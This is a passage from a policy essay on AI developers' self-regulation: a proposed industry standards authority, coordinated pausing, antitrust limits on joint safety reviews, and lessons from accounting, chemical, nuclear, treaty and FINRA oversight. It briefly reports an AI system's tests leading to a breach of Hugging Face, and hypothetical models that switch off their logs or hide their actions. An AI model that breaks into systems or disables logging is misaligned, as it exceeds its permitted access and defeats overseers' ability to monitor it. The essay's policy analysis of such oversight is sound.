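The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the draft plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

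According to 李, the Authority would have four main tasks: supporting third-party testing before release, writing rules for reporting incidents, specifying how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made, and accrediting auditors. Specifying how to carry out the promises could prevent some disputes. Developers have made many promises in general terms, and it is hard for two companies to settle whether a model meets a promise if neither knows exactly what the promise requires.

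The planners haven't agreed whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources to keep up and want to add tests to its programme. If both bodies tested the same model and got different results, a developer could cite whichever result it preferred, unless the planners settled in advance which one counted.

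It is also unclear what the Authority could do to a company that failed a test or broke a reporting rule because, as Stan notes, nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Without any, it would resemble the Frontier Model Forum with better tests. A power to expel members might worry a company whose customers cared about membership. A power to stop releases would matter much more but would also raise the most serious problem under competition law.

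Membership is also undecided. The Authority would write the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. 李 reports that these would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models at first, but could later if a model became capable enough. Three competitors would therefore help decide which of their rivals must submit to tests.

The working group has considered several prominent people for its leadership, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. According to 李, the group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. Few people without such ties know the subject as well as Barnes and Christiano do. But an adviser who also ran an evaluation organisation could help write the accreditation rules for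 that organisation and its competitors. The Authority would need a rule about who steps aside from which decisions.

### Objections and replies

Zuckerberg and other opponents of new oversight can argue that developers already have reason to hold back a dangerous model, because releasing one may lose them customers, expose them to lawsuits and damage their reputation. They can also argue that a developer can judge the timing of a release better than a committee of rivals, who may want a delay for their own reasons. The food-safety model supports part of this argument. In the earlier example, a developer that expected an incident to cost it $60 million installed a monitor without the threat of a law.

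At $50 million, though, the developer in that example waited. Existing incentives work when the developer bears most of the cost of an accident, but work badly when strangers do. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into Hugging Face, yet it hadn't been running its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the breach. Reputational pressure was real but came only after the damage, when OpenAI paused some training at its own expense.

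Huang objected on different grounds, calling talk of AI destroying humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reports. If he is right about the risk, the burdens of most of these schemes outweigh their benefits. His company sells chips to AI developers and would lose sales in a slowdown, while evaluators would gain work from a testing requirement, but these interests don't settle whether he is right. Even if he is right about extinction, a standards body could still be worth having because hacking by AI agents has already happened.

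Developers outside the three companies worry about exclusion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Two months later, Cohere signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits his claim that he objects to being left out rather than to standards themselves, although the declaration carries no penalties and signing it committed Cohere to little.

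Test requirements can hurt small developers even if nobody intends it. If the required tests cost $10 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue to test one model, while a developer with $100 million would spend 10%. The large developer might gain from a costly standard because it would hurt smaller competitors far more.

Open models raise a further difficulty because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy. One remedy proposed in the invented dispute was a monitor, but a user who runs an open model on private computers can remove it. The developer can't shut down those copies either, so it is unclear how the shutdown promise in the Paris Call would apply to them. If the Authority required a particular kind of monitor, it could rule out open models altogether. Open developers could at least meet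 a standard for the model's own behaviour, such as a limit on how often it switches off a log.

The companies behind the Authority can reply that open developers would mostly escape the first round of tests, so the founders would bear the immediate burden. They can also argue that an open model deserves stricter testing because its developer can't recall it. That is a sound reason for treating it differently, but it doesn't answer Gomez's objection, because a developer that stays outside at first may have no vote on the tests that later apply to it. The planners could address this by giving outsiders seats before the first standard appears, much as California requires its working groups to include engineers from competing companies.

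Other critics doubt that an industry can police itself. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. The Authority is open to this criticism because its founders would probably fund it, help choose its leaders and influence which models it examines. If it told one of them to wait six weeks, that company could leave. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public worry without solving the problem.

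The founders can answer that they asked for federal oversight first and didn't get it. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes", so the realistic alternative in late 2026 is no common standard. Hassabis's point about money and expertise also has merit, because a public body would struggle to match the industry's salaries and computing power.

The critics are right about enforcement, because a company that can leave at will has little to fear from the Authority. Their case against its standards is weaker, because if the Authority published a good method for testing whether a model hides its actions, anyone could use it, including a regulator that distrusted the Authority. The greater danger is that legislators treat the Authority as a reason not to pass a law. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies act voluntarily to prevent such a law, and the public can end up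 with less protection than the law would have given.

### *Coordinated Pausing* and the problem of stopping together

The legal problem appears most clearly in a scheme that predates all of these proposals. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described how developers might stop work together when a model turns out to be dangerous. Felstead sets out the steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
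2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step, a shared pause, distinguishes the scheme from an ordinary safety test. If only the developer that found the danger stopped, its rivals would overtake it, and every developer would have a reason to test less carefully. A shared pause removes most of the disadvantage of reporting a danger. But a lagging developer could then gain from a failed test, because the leaders would have to stop too. The scheme therefore needs someone to confirm that a failure is genuine before others act on it.

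Alaga and Schuett considered several ways to organise the pause. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure. They might sign an agreement with one another, or each contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. A government could also require pauses by law.

Felstead ranks these versions by their risk under antitrust law, as competition law is called in the United States. A developer that decides alone to pause takes little risk, because the law targets agreements. A signed agreement between developers is the riskiest. Contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. A statute requiring the pause would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring.

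The legally safest voluntary scheme is also the least useful, because a developer will hesitate to stop work if it can't be sure that others will too. To reassure one another, developers need commitments, notices, inspections and consequences for cheating, and a prosecutor could use each of these as evidence of an agreement.

The same reasoning applies to the Standards Authority. If it could order members to hold back a model, it would resemble the shared auditor, except that three of the companies it supervised would have founded it. FINRA works under federal supervision, which a purely private body wouldn't have. The planners may have left the Authority's powers unspecified for political reasons, but their lawyers would have good reason to keep those powers limited.

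### How American law treats three kinds of cooperation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se. In these cases, the plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement, and the court won't consider their reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can respond that the companies could have achieved the same benefits with less restriction.

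A joint safety review can involve very different kinds of cooperation:

| What the developers do | Likely treatment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods | Rule of reason | The standard shuts out a competitor |
| Share test results | Rule of reason | The results reveal launch plans or other commercial secrets |
| Agree to delay a release | Possibly illegal per se | The court refuses to hear the safety argument |

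Sharing test methods is the safest of these. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that jointly developed tests help companies find dangers that each would miss alone. Such tests don't stop anyone from releasing a product. The risk is that a standard may favour the companies that wrote it. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, arguing that plastic was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that this lobbying was not immune from antitrust law. A developer of open models could bring a similar case if the Standards Authority's members wrote a test that only closed models could pass.

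Sharing review results is also usually defensible under competition law. If a reviewing developer tells its rival that a model switched off its log in 12 of 200 runs, this has little effect on competition. It is riskier for the rival to reply with its launch date, price and planned features, because competitors can use such information to avoid competing, even without an explicit agreement. The companies can reduce this risk by letting only safety staff see the results and keeping commercial plans out of their reports.

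Competition law makes it harder to review unreleased models jointly, because the model itself reveals what a rival is about to sell. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models in 2025 because they feared attention from regulators. Neither company gave that reason. If Felstead is right, competition law helped limit the exercise to models that were already public, so the results could not affect the decision to release them.

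An agreement to delay is the most exposed to antitrust challenge because it limits, at least temporarily, what competitors offer customers, and courts have long treated output limits as a classic antitrust offence. The safety argument might not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

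Felstead takes his statement of the per se rule from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because sports teams can't produce a league without agreeing on some limits, though it still struck down the television plan. Developers could argue that a joint review also needs some limits to work, such as a promise not to release the model during the ten days of testing. Courts call a limit that supports a legitimate joint project an ancillary restraint, and they usually judge it under the rule of reason. An open-ended pause across the industry would be much harder to defend this way. Felstead also thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, since AI could harm people who never bought anything.

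In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The Commission did not object to the carmakers' work on common technical standards, such as the shape of the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. Two AI developers that quietly agreed not to press each other on safety would have a similar problem. Competition law can therefore discourage developers from agreeing to be lenient with each other, as well as from taking precautions jointly.

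The invented dispute shows how easily a review could breach competition law. If the two developers settled on three weeks of retraining plus a monitor, one competitor would be agreeing with another to delay its product. They would be safer agreeing on a repair, such as reducing how often the log is switched off, than on a release date. It would be safer still for the reviewing developer to report its findings and let the other decide alone. But then the two would no longer negotiate the remedy, and the reviewed developer might choose the one-week fix.

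### Safe harbours and the argument over a waiver

Even a small legal risk can prevent a settlement. In the earlier example of two developers, the reviewing developer wanted a remedy worth at least $10 million, and the reviewed developer would accept one costing up to $20 million. Suppose the remedy is an agreed delay, and each company sees a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit over it, with damages of $20 million. American antitrust law triples private damages, so each expects to lose $6 million by agreeing. The reviewing developer now needs a remedy worth at least $16 million, but the reviewed developer will accept one costing at most $14 million, so they can't settle. Without tripling, each would expect to lose $2 million, and any remedy between $12 million and $18 million would suit both.

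The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers this kind of relief for joint research by limiting damages to the actual loss and requiring courts to apply the rule of reason. Many joint safety tests could qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover an agreed delay. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and a public process for reviewing them.

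Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would protect warnings about vulnerabilities and perhaps test results, but not agreements to delay.

The antitrust agencies could act sooner than Congress. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked for protection for safety work. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Neither route fully protects a company, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the federal agencies' position.

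Three days after Amodei's September call, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, objected to companies asking for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, and that the exemption would let the established companies stop competing with one another. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination. In October, the administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

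Ferguson's argument is strong against a broad exemption. If a few companies could lawfully agree to slow down, they could also use the slowdown to protect their profits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were doing so. The argument is weaker against clear guidance on sharing tests, which doesn't limit what anyone can sell. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines when he was an ordinary commissioner. Anthropic has asked for this kind of guidance since at least 2024, well before the current push for regulation.

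Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without an antitrust waiver. Antitrust experts who criticised Amodei's proposal also thought that existing law allowed some cooperation against catastrophic risks. Several pointed to an earlier statement by the American agencies that companies may share cybersecurity information.

Lehane and Amodei may be talking about different things. Lehane was defending conversations about safety, and he is probably right about those. Amodei also asked for a waiver for conversations, but in an essay that called for slower development. Talks about pace can easily turn into an agreement on when to release models. Law360 describes the companies' later request as a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's "narrow waiver". The White House has encouraged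 the companies to work on standards, and its September accord has them meet regularly to discuss them. It can support this work and oppose an exemption for a slowdown without contradicting itself.

U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate releases as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection, and the question was still open in November. Until Congress or a court settles it, two developers can reduce their legal risk by involving a public authority. In Europe, the reviewed developer could offer its repair to the AI Office, and the Commission could make it binding. The rivals would still have exchanged test results, but the delay would result from a regulator's decision instead of an agreement between competitors. The United States has no equivalent procedure for frontier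 models, so American developers that want to settle on a delay must either accept the legal risk of agreeing on it or leave one of them to decide alone.

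## The record of peer review in other industries

AI developers have published only one full round of tests on each other's models. Other industries have longer records. American accountants regulated themselves through peer review for almost 25 years, and chemical companies and nuclear operators set up their own schemes. The evidence from these industries includes hundreds of graded reviews and years of pollution data. But companies often chose whether to join a scheme or who would review them, so differences between members and non-members may reflect who joined rather than what the scheme did.

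### Accountants who graded one another

Each audit firm checks the accounts of many companies, so one careless firm can mislead many investors. After several scandals in the 1970s, the American accounting profession began to regulate itself through its association, the AICPA. Firms that audited companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, had to undergo a peer review every three years.

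A firm could choose to be reviewed by a team the AICPA appointed, by a private association of firms, or by another single firm. The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, mainly to judge the firm's quality controls. They issued an opinion, which the AICPA published. A clean opinion meant they had found no significant weaknesses. They could also report significant weaknesses in an otherwise favourable opinion, or issue a "modified" or "adverse" opinion if the weaknesses were serious. The AICPA didn't let two firms review each other, because it feared collusion. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 reviews of each other would have broken that rule.

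Critics thought reviewers went easy on their colleagues. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested whether clients learned anything from the reviewers' opinions. They collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003 and counted the SEC-registered clients that each reviewed firm gained and lost in the 12 months after its review.

| Opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
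|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Significant weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 4.9% | 29.3% |

The largest effect depends on very few firms, since only 12 of the 41 firms with the worst opinions had a net loss of clients. But the general pattern remained when Hilary and Lennox excluded those 41 firms, and when they controlled for firm size, lawsuits and earlier changes in client numbers.

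Hilary and Lennox found no link between the opinions and client losses in the 12 months before the opinions came out, as would be expected if clients had not already been leaving bad firms. They also sorted the weaknesses by whether a client could have noticed them without the review, and found that clients reacted only to those they could not have noticed. The sorting was a matter of judgement, but both tests suggest that the reviews gave clients new information.

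Reviewers were harsher on competitors. Hilary and Lennox counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if they were within a set distance of each other. With that distance set at 50 miles, their estimate implies that a firm with a 50% chance of a clean opinion from a non-competitor would have about a 35% chance from a competitor.

That could mean competitors exaggerated faults or friendlier reviewers overlooked them. Hilary and Lennox worried more about the second, because a lenient review could lead clients to think a weak firm was good. Reviewed firms could object in a letter to the AICPA, and no firm disagreed with its review in the sampled letters, which is some evidence against exaggeration. But a firm could have argued with its reviewer before the opinion came out, so the letters don't show that the two sides always agreed.

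This is more encouraging for AI developers than the bargaining models might suggest. A rival's commercial interest made reviews stricter without causing many formal disputes. But a bad opinion did little harm to most firms, and 32% of the firms in the sample had no SEC-registered clients to lose. A rival that could delay an AI model worth billions would have much more reason to exaggerate the problems it found.

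### What clients learned after the inspectors arrived

Peer review of audit firms lost its political support when the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) reports that Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean review in December 2001. Shortly afterwards, Andersen admitted shredding documents related to its work for Enron.

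The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an independent inspector under SEC supervision. *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession*, a PCAOB speech, traces American policy from a fairly hands-off approach to negotiated oversight of self-regulation, and then to independent oversight by law. The PCAOB chooses its own inspectors, who can't be current employees of audit firms. They began work in 2004 and inspect firms with at least 100 public clients every year and smaller firms every three years.

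Lennox and Pittman compared 545 of the Board's inspection reports with 1,982 peer reviews. Clients continued to react to peer reviews, but they showed no reliable reaction to the inspection reports. Among firms with several reported faults, 32% gained clients overall and 34% lost them. Firms without reported faults did somewhat better on average, but the gap fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a weak reaction is still possible.

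The format of the reports seems to explain much of this. Peer reviewers gave each firm an overall grade and published weaknesses in its quality controls, and clients reacted most to these disclosures. The PCAOB gives no overall grade, and under the Act it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Clients therefore learn about individual faulty audits but not whether the firm has a general problem.

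If the law restricts what an independent examiner publishes, customers can thus learn less from its review than they did from a competitor's. The secrecy encourages firms to fix problems on time, because a firm that does so can protect its reputation. Two AI developers could use the same rule in a joint review. In the invented dispute, the reviewing developer could agree to keep the 6% result private for three months and publish it if the other developer hadn't fixed the problem by then. Customers would learn less, but the reviewed developer would have a reason to fix the problem.

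Clients' behaviour is weak evidence of whether audits improved. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, Lennox and Pittman credited inspections with a "remedial role" in an earlier version of their paper, even though clients couldn't see the improvement in the reports. Other research is mixed. Lennox and Pittman cite one study in which the inspectors' reports helped to identify companies with poor-quality earnings figures and peer reviews didn't. In another study, based on an insurer's private records, audit firms with bad peer reviews were more likely to overwork their staff and accept risky clients.

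Audit firms also tried to avoid strict reviewers. Lennox and Pittman found that firms changed reviewers in 18 of 26 cases (69%) after a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 283 of 881 (32%) after a better one. Once government inspections began, the firms with the worst peer reviews were the most likely to leave the peer review programme. A developer that can choose which rival tests its next model could also avoid strict reviewers.

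The PCAOB appears to have used earlier peer reviews to decide which firms to inspect first. Among firms with an earlier peer review, 12.2% of those it inspected in 2004 had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 2.9% in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007. An AI regulator with few staff could likewise use joint reviews to decide which developers to inspect first.

Open disagreement also became common. In 86 cases, a firm disputed the inspectors' findings and the PCAOB printed its reply with the report. The inspectors may have been stricter than peer reviewers, or less familiar with current practice. Firms may also have always disagreed with some findings but had less reason to say so when they had chosen the reviewer. The absence of public disputes under peer review therefore doesn't prove that it resolved disagreements well.

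### Chemical companies without sanctions

Trade associations rarely police their members' effect on the environment. According to Jennifer Nash, who has studied their environmental codes, they have done so only in industries that citizens and officials consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The American chemical industry had this reputation in the 1980s. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

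In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. It contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but no targets for cutting pollution. Companies graded their own progress and sent the results to the association, which did not require anyone outside the company to check them. By the late 1990s, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

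In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. About 130 companies took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some do far more damage per pound than others. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

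Dirtier companies were more likely to join. So were large companies, those with well-known names and those that concentrated on chemicals. These companies had more to lose if the industry's reputation got worse, while a dirty company could use membership to look respectable. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem as adverse selection, along with free riding and moral hazard, where a member joins but doesn't do the work.

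A simple comparison of members with non-members is misleading because the companies that joined were dirtier. Dirtier companies generally improved faster, perhaps because they hadn't yet made the cheap repairs, so members should have improved faster even if the programme did nothing. After King and Lenox allowed for this, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, at about a ninth of the typical variation in a company's yearly improvement.

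The evidence that the programme slowed its members' improvement is weaker than this suggests. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences between members and non-members. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It's safer to conclude that the programme didn't noticeably speed up its members' improvement.

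King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1989, the yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 points for members. When they looked at individual facilities instead of whole companies, members' improvement sped up noticeably, but still less than non-members'. Responsible Care might have helped the whole industry by drawing attention to companies outside the programme, although stricter regulation or cheaper technology could explain the same trend.

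Members may have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more honestly. The study covered only emissions, and members may have made more progress on worker safety or transport accidents. Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so slower improvement didn't mean that members were getting worse.

The industry later accepted part of the criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme, according to a federal report.

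In the original Responsible Care programme, no rival examined the members' work, so it was weaker in that respect than a joint safety review and closer to a general safety pledge such as the White House accord. King and Lenox's results give reason to doubt that signing such a pledge changes what a company does, and to expect that some companies sign because they have something to hide.

### When a promise leads to better behaviour

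Some companies keep voluntary promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They examined which facilities improved after committing to find and report their own violations.

Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

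The result about threats seems to contradict the bargaining models, in which a stronger threat usually produces a stronger agreement. Selection may again be part of the explanation, because a facility that promises to comply only after a regulator threatens it was probably less willing to begin with. The models also mostly predict what a company will agree to, whereas Short and Toffel measured what it did afterwards. A threat could persuade a developer to join a joint review, but regular inspections could still matter more for whether it fixes the problems the review finds.

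Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) tested their theory that companies clean up to prevent new laws. They compared toxic releases across US states, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to these groups. This fits the theory, but members might also have sued polluters, complained to local managers or bought other products. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outside pressure was associated with cleaner production than it is evidence of which kind of pressure worked.

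These results and the chemical study suggest that peer pressure and promises work best on companies that are already fairly careful. An AI developer with a record of ignoring its own safety rules would therefore be the least likely to act on a review, even though it needs one most.

### How nuclear operators made peer review count

The most encouraging case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. Joseph Rees's account of the operators' response, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from their belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

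INPO sent teams of its own staff and experienced people from other operators to each plant. The teams watched plant workers do their jobs, checked maintenance and training, and wrote a detailed report for the plant's management. INPO also rated each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the reports and ratings confidential, partly so that workers would speak openly about mistakes.

INPO's president went through the confidential ratings at a yearly meeting of the heads of all the companies. This made the ratings harder to ignore, because these peers' opinions mattered most to a chief executive. An executive whose plant was rated badly sat among colleagues who knew that it put their own plants at risk. They could press him to improve, and many offered to send staff to help.

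The operators' mutual insurer also required its members to belong to INPO and considered their ratings when it set premiums. Federal law gave operators another reason to care about each other's plants. Since 1975, every reactor operator in the country has had to contribute to the damages, up to a limit, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

Shared liability can end a tacit agreement between two developers to ignore each other's faults. In the earlier example, a repair cost the reviewed developer $15 million and was worth $6 million to its rival, so both did better by keeping quiet. Suppose an accident would also cost the rival $100 million through a shared insurance pool, and the fault has a 10% chance of causing one. The repair is then worth another $10 million to the rival, or $16 million in total. Each developer now gains more from the other's repairs than it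 pays for its own, so both do better by insisting on them.

INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could shut a plant down. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much peer review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not made enough of the improvements it promised. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put its harshest criticism to the company's leaders, which helped to remove the chairman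 and president in early 1988.

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s, and no accident as serious as Three Mile Island has happened in the country since. Rees gave INPO much of the credit. It's hard to say how much INPO deserves, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period and every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare with.

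In 1985, the NRC accepted training programme accreditation from INPO, the industry's own body, instead of writing binding rules. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this voluntary scheme wasn't enough because Congress had called for binding requirements. Two years later, the same court let the NRC keep INPO's safety reports from the public, reasoning that companies might otherwise stop handing over such reports voluntarily. An American AI regulator might be able to offer joint reviews some similar protection, but it couldn't use them to avoid a duty that Congress had imposed.

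### Asking for clarification before an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to setting out in law when a dispute should move from talks to compulsory inspection. Under Article IX, a state that doubts whether another is complying should, whenever possible, first try to resolve the matter by exchanging information and consulting. The other state has ten days to send enough information to answer the doubt.

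If that doesn't work, the first state can take its questions to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The Council passes them on within 24 hours, and the questioned state again has ten days to reply. The Council can also ask for a group of experts to study the matter. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the first state can request a special meeting of all the treaty's members.

A state can also request a challenge inspection, in which international inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, without finishing the consultations first. The accused state can't refuse, and the Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. An inspection is therefore a much more certain threat than the 25% chance of an audit in the invented dispute.

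The treaty also protects secrets during an inspection. The accused state can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation. Two AI developers could agree on something similar, for example by letting a reviewer pick 50 transcripts at random from a collection that the reviewer couldn't copy.

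No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, and there appears to be no public record of one since. This might mean that consultations work so well that no state needs to go further, but it could also mean that states raised their doubts, received poor answers and gave up.

At least one known dispute fits the less hopeful explanation. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to question Russia about the 2020 nerve agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia denied responsibility and replied with questions of its own. The dispute remained open, but no state requested a challenge inspection. In Syria, the treaty organisation investigated repeated reports of chemical attacks through a special fact-finding mission rather than a challenge inspection.

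States have reasons not to request an inspection of another state. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. The suspected material may be gone when the inspectors arrive, and a search that finds nothing would help a guilty state look innocent. The accused state may also request an inspection in return. A developer considering whether to report a rival to a regulator has similar worries. If AI developers set up an escalation procedure and never use it, outsiders should ask how many disputes began and how each one ended before calling the procedure a success.

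### FINRA's legal powers

Demis Hassabis modelled his AI testing proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that gets its powers from federal law. FINRA's powers go well beyond those of any scheme described so far except the treaty.

Almost every American firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to FINRA. It can demand documents and testimony from members, and can suspend or bar people who refuse. It can also fine or expel a firm. Expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public, so a member can't escape a bad finding by resigning. If an AI scheme had the same power, a developer that rejected the findings would have to stop selling its models.

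The government supervises FINRA closely in return. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that loses at the SEC can appeal to a federal court. These checks make it harder for large members to use the rules against small ones, a concern that Cohere's Aidan Gomez has raised about AI.

Even FINRA's powers have limits. In 2011, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA couldn't sue to collect its fines, although a firm that doesn't pay can lose its membership. In 2024, another appeals court provisionally stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because it thought a private body probably couldn't lawfully put a company out of business without government review. The planned AI standards body would have a much weaker legal basis for keeping a company out of the market.

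FINRA shows what a government has to add to an industry body before a member must take an unwelcome finding seriously. Its examiners are full-time staff rather than competitors, and membership is compulsory, so it isn't evidence that companies can settle safety disputes among themselves.

### Which conditions AI developers share

According to King, effective programmes face pressure from governments or campaigners, have clear and impartial checks (often by third parties), and give members a forum where they can change the rules. The table below compares the cases on the first two of these features and on three others that affected the outcome.

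| Case | Does one member's failure hurt the others? | Who checks? | What does a bad result cost? | Which authority can act? | Can a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting peer review | Somewhat, through the profession's reputation | Usually another firm, which the reviewed firm chooses | Some clients | The SEC | Not while it audits public companies |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes, through reputation | The company itself | Usually nothing | Environmental regulators, but only for breaches of law | Yes |
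| INPO | Yes, through reputation, regulation and shared liability | INPO staff and other operators | Peer pressure and higher premiums | The NRC, which can close a plant | Only at great cost |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Somewhat, because a violation weakens the ban | Other states first, then international inspectors | Diplomatic pressure and possible sanctions | The treaty's members and the UN Security Council | Yes, with 90 days' notice |
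| FINRA | Somewhat, through investors' trust | FINRA staff | Fines, suspension or expulsion | The SEC | Not while it deals with the public |
| Joint AI safety review | Somewhat, through reputation and new laws | A rival | Bad publicity, if anyone publishes | The EU's AI Office, and a mixture of American authorities | Yes |

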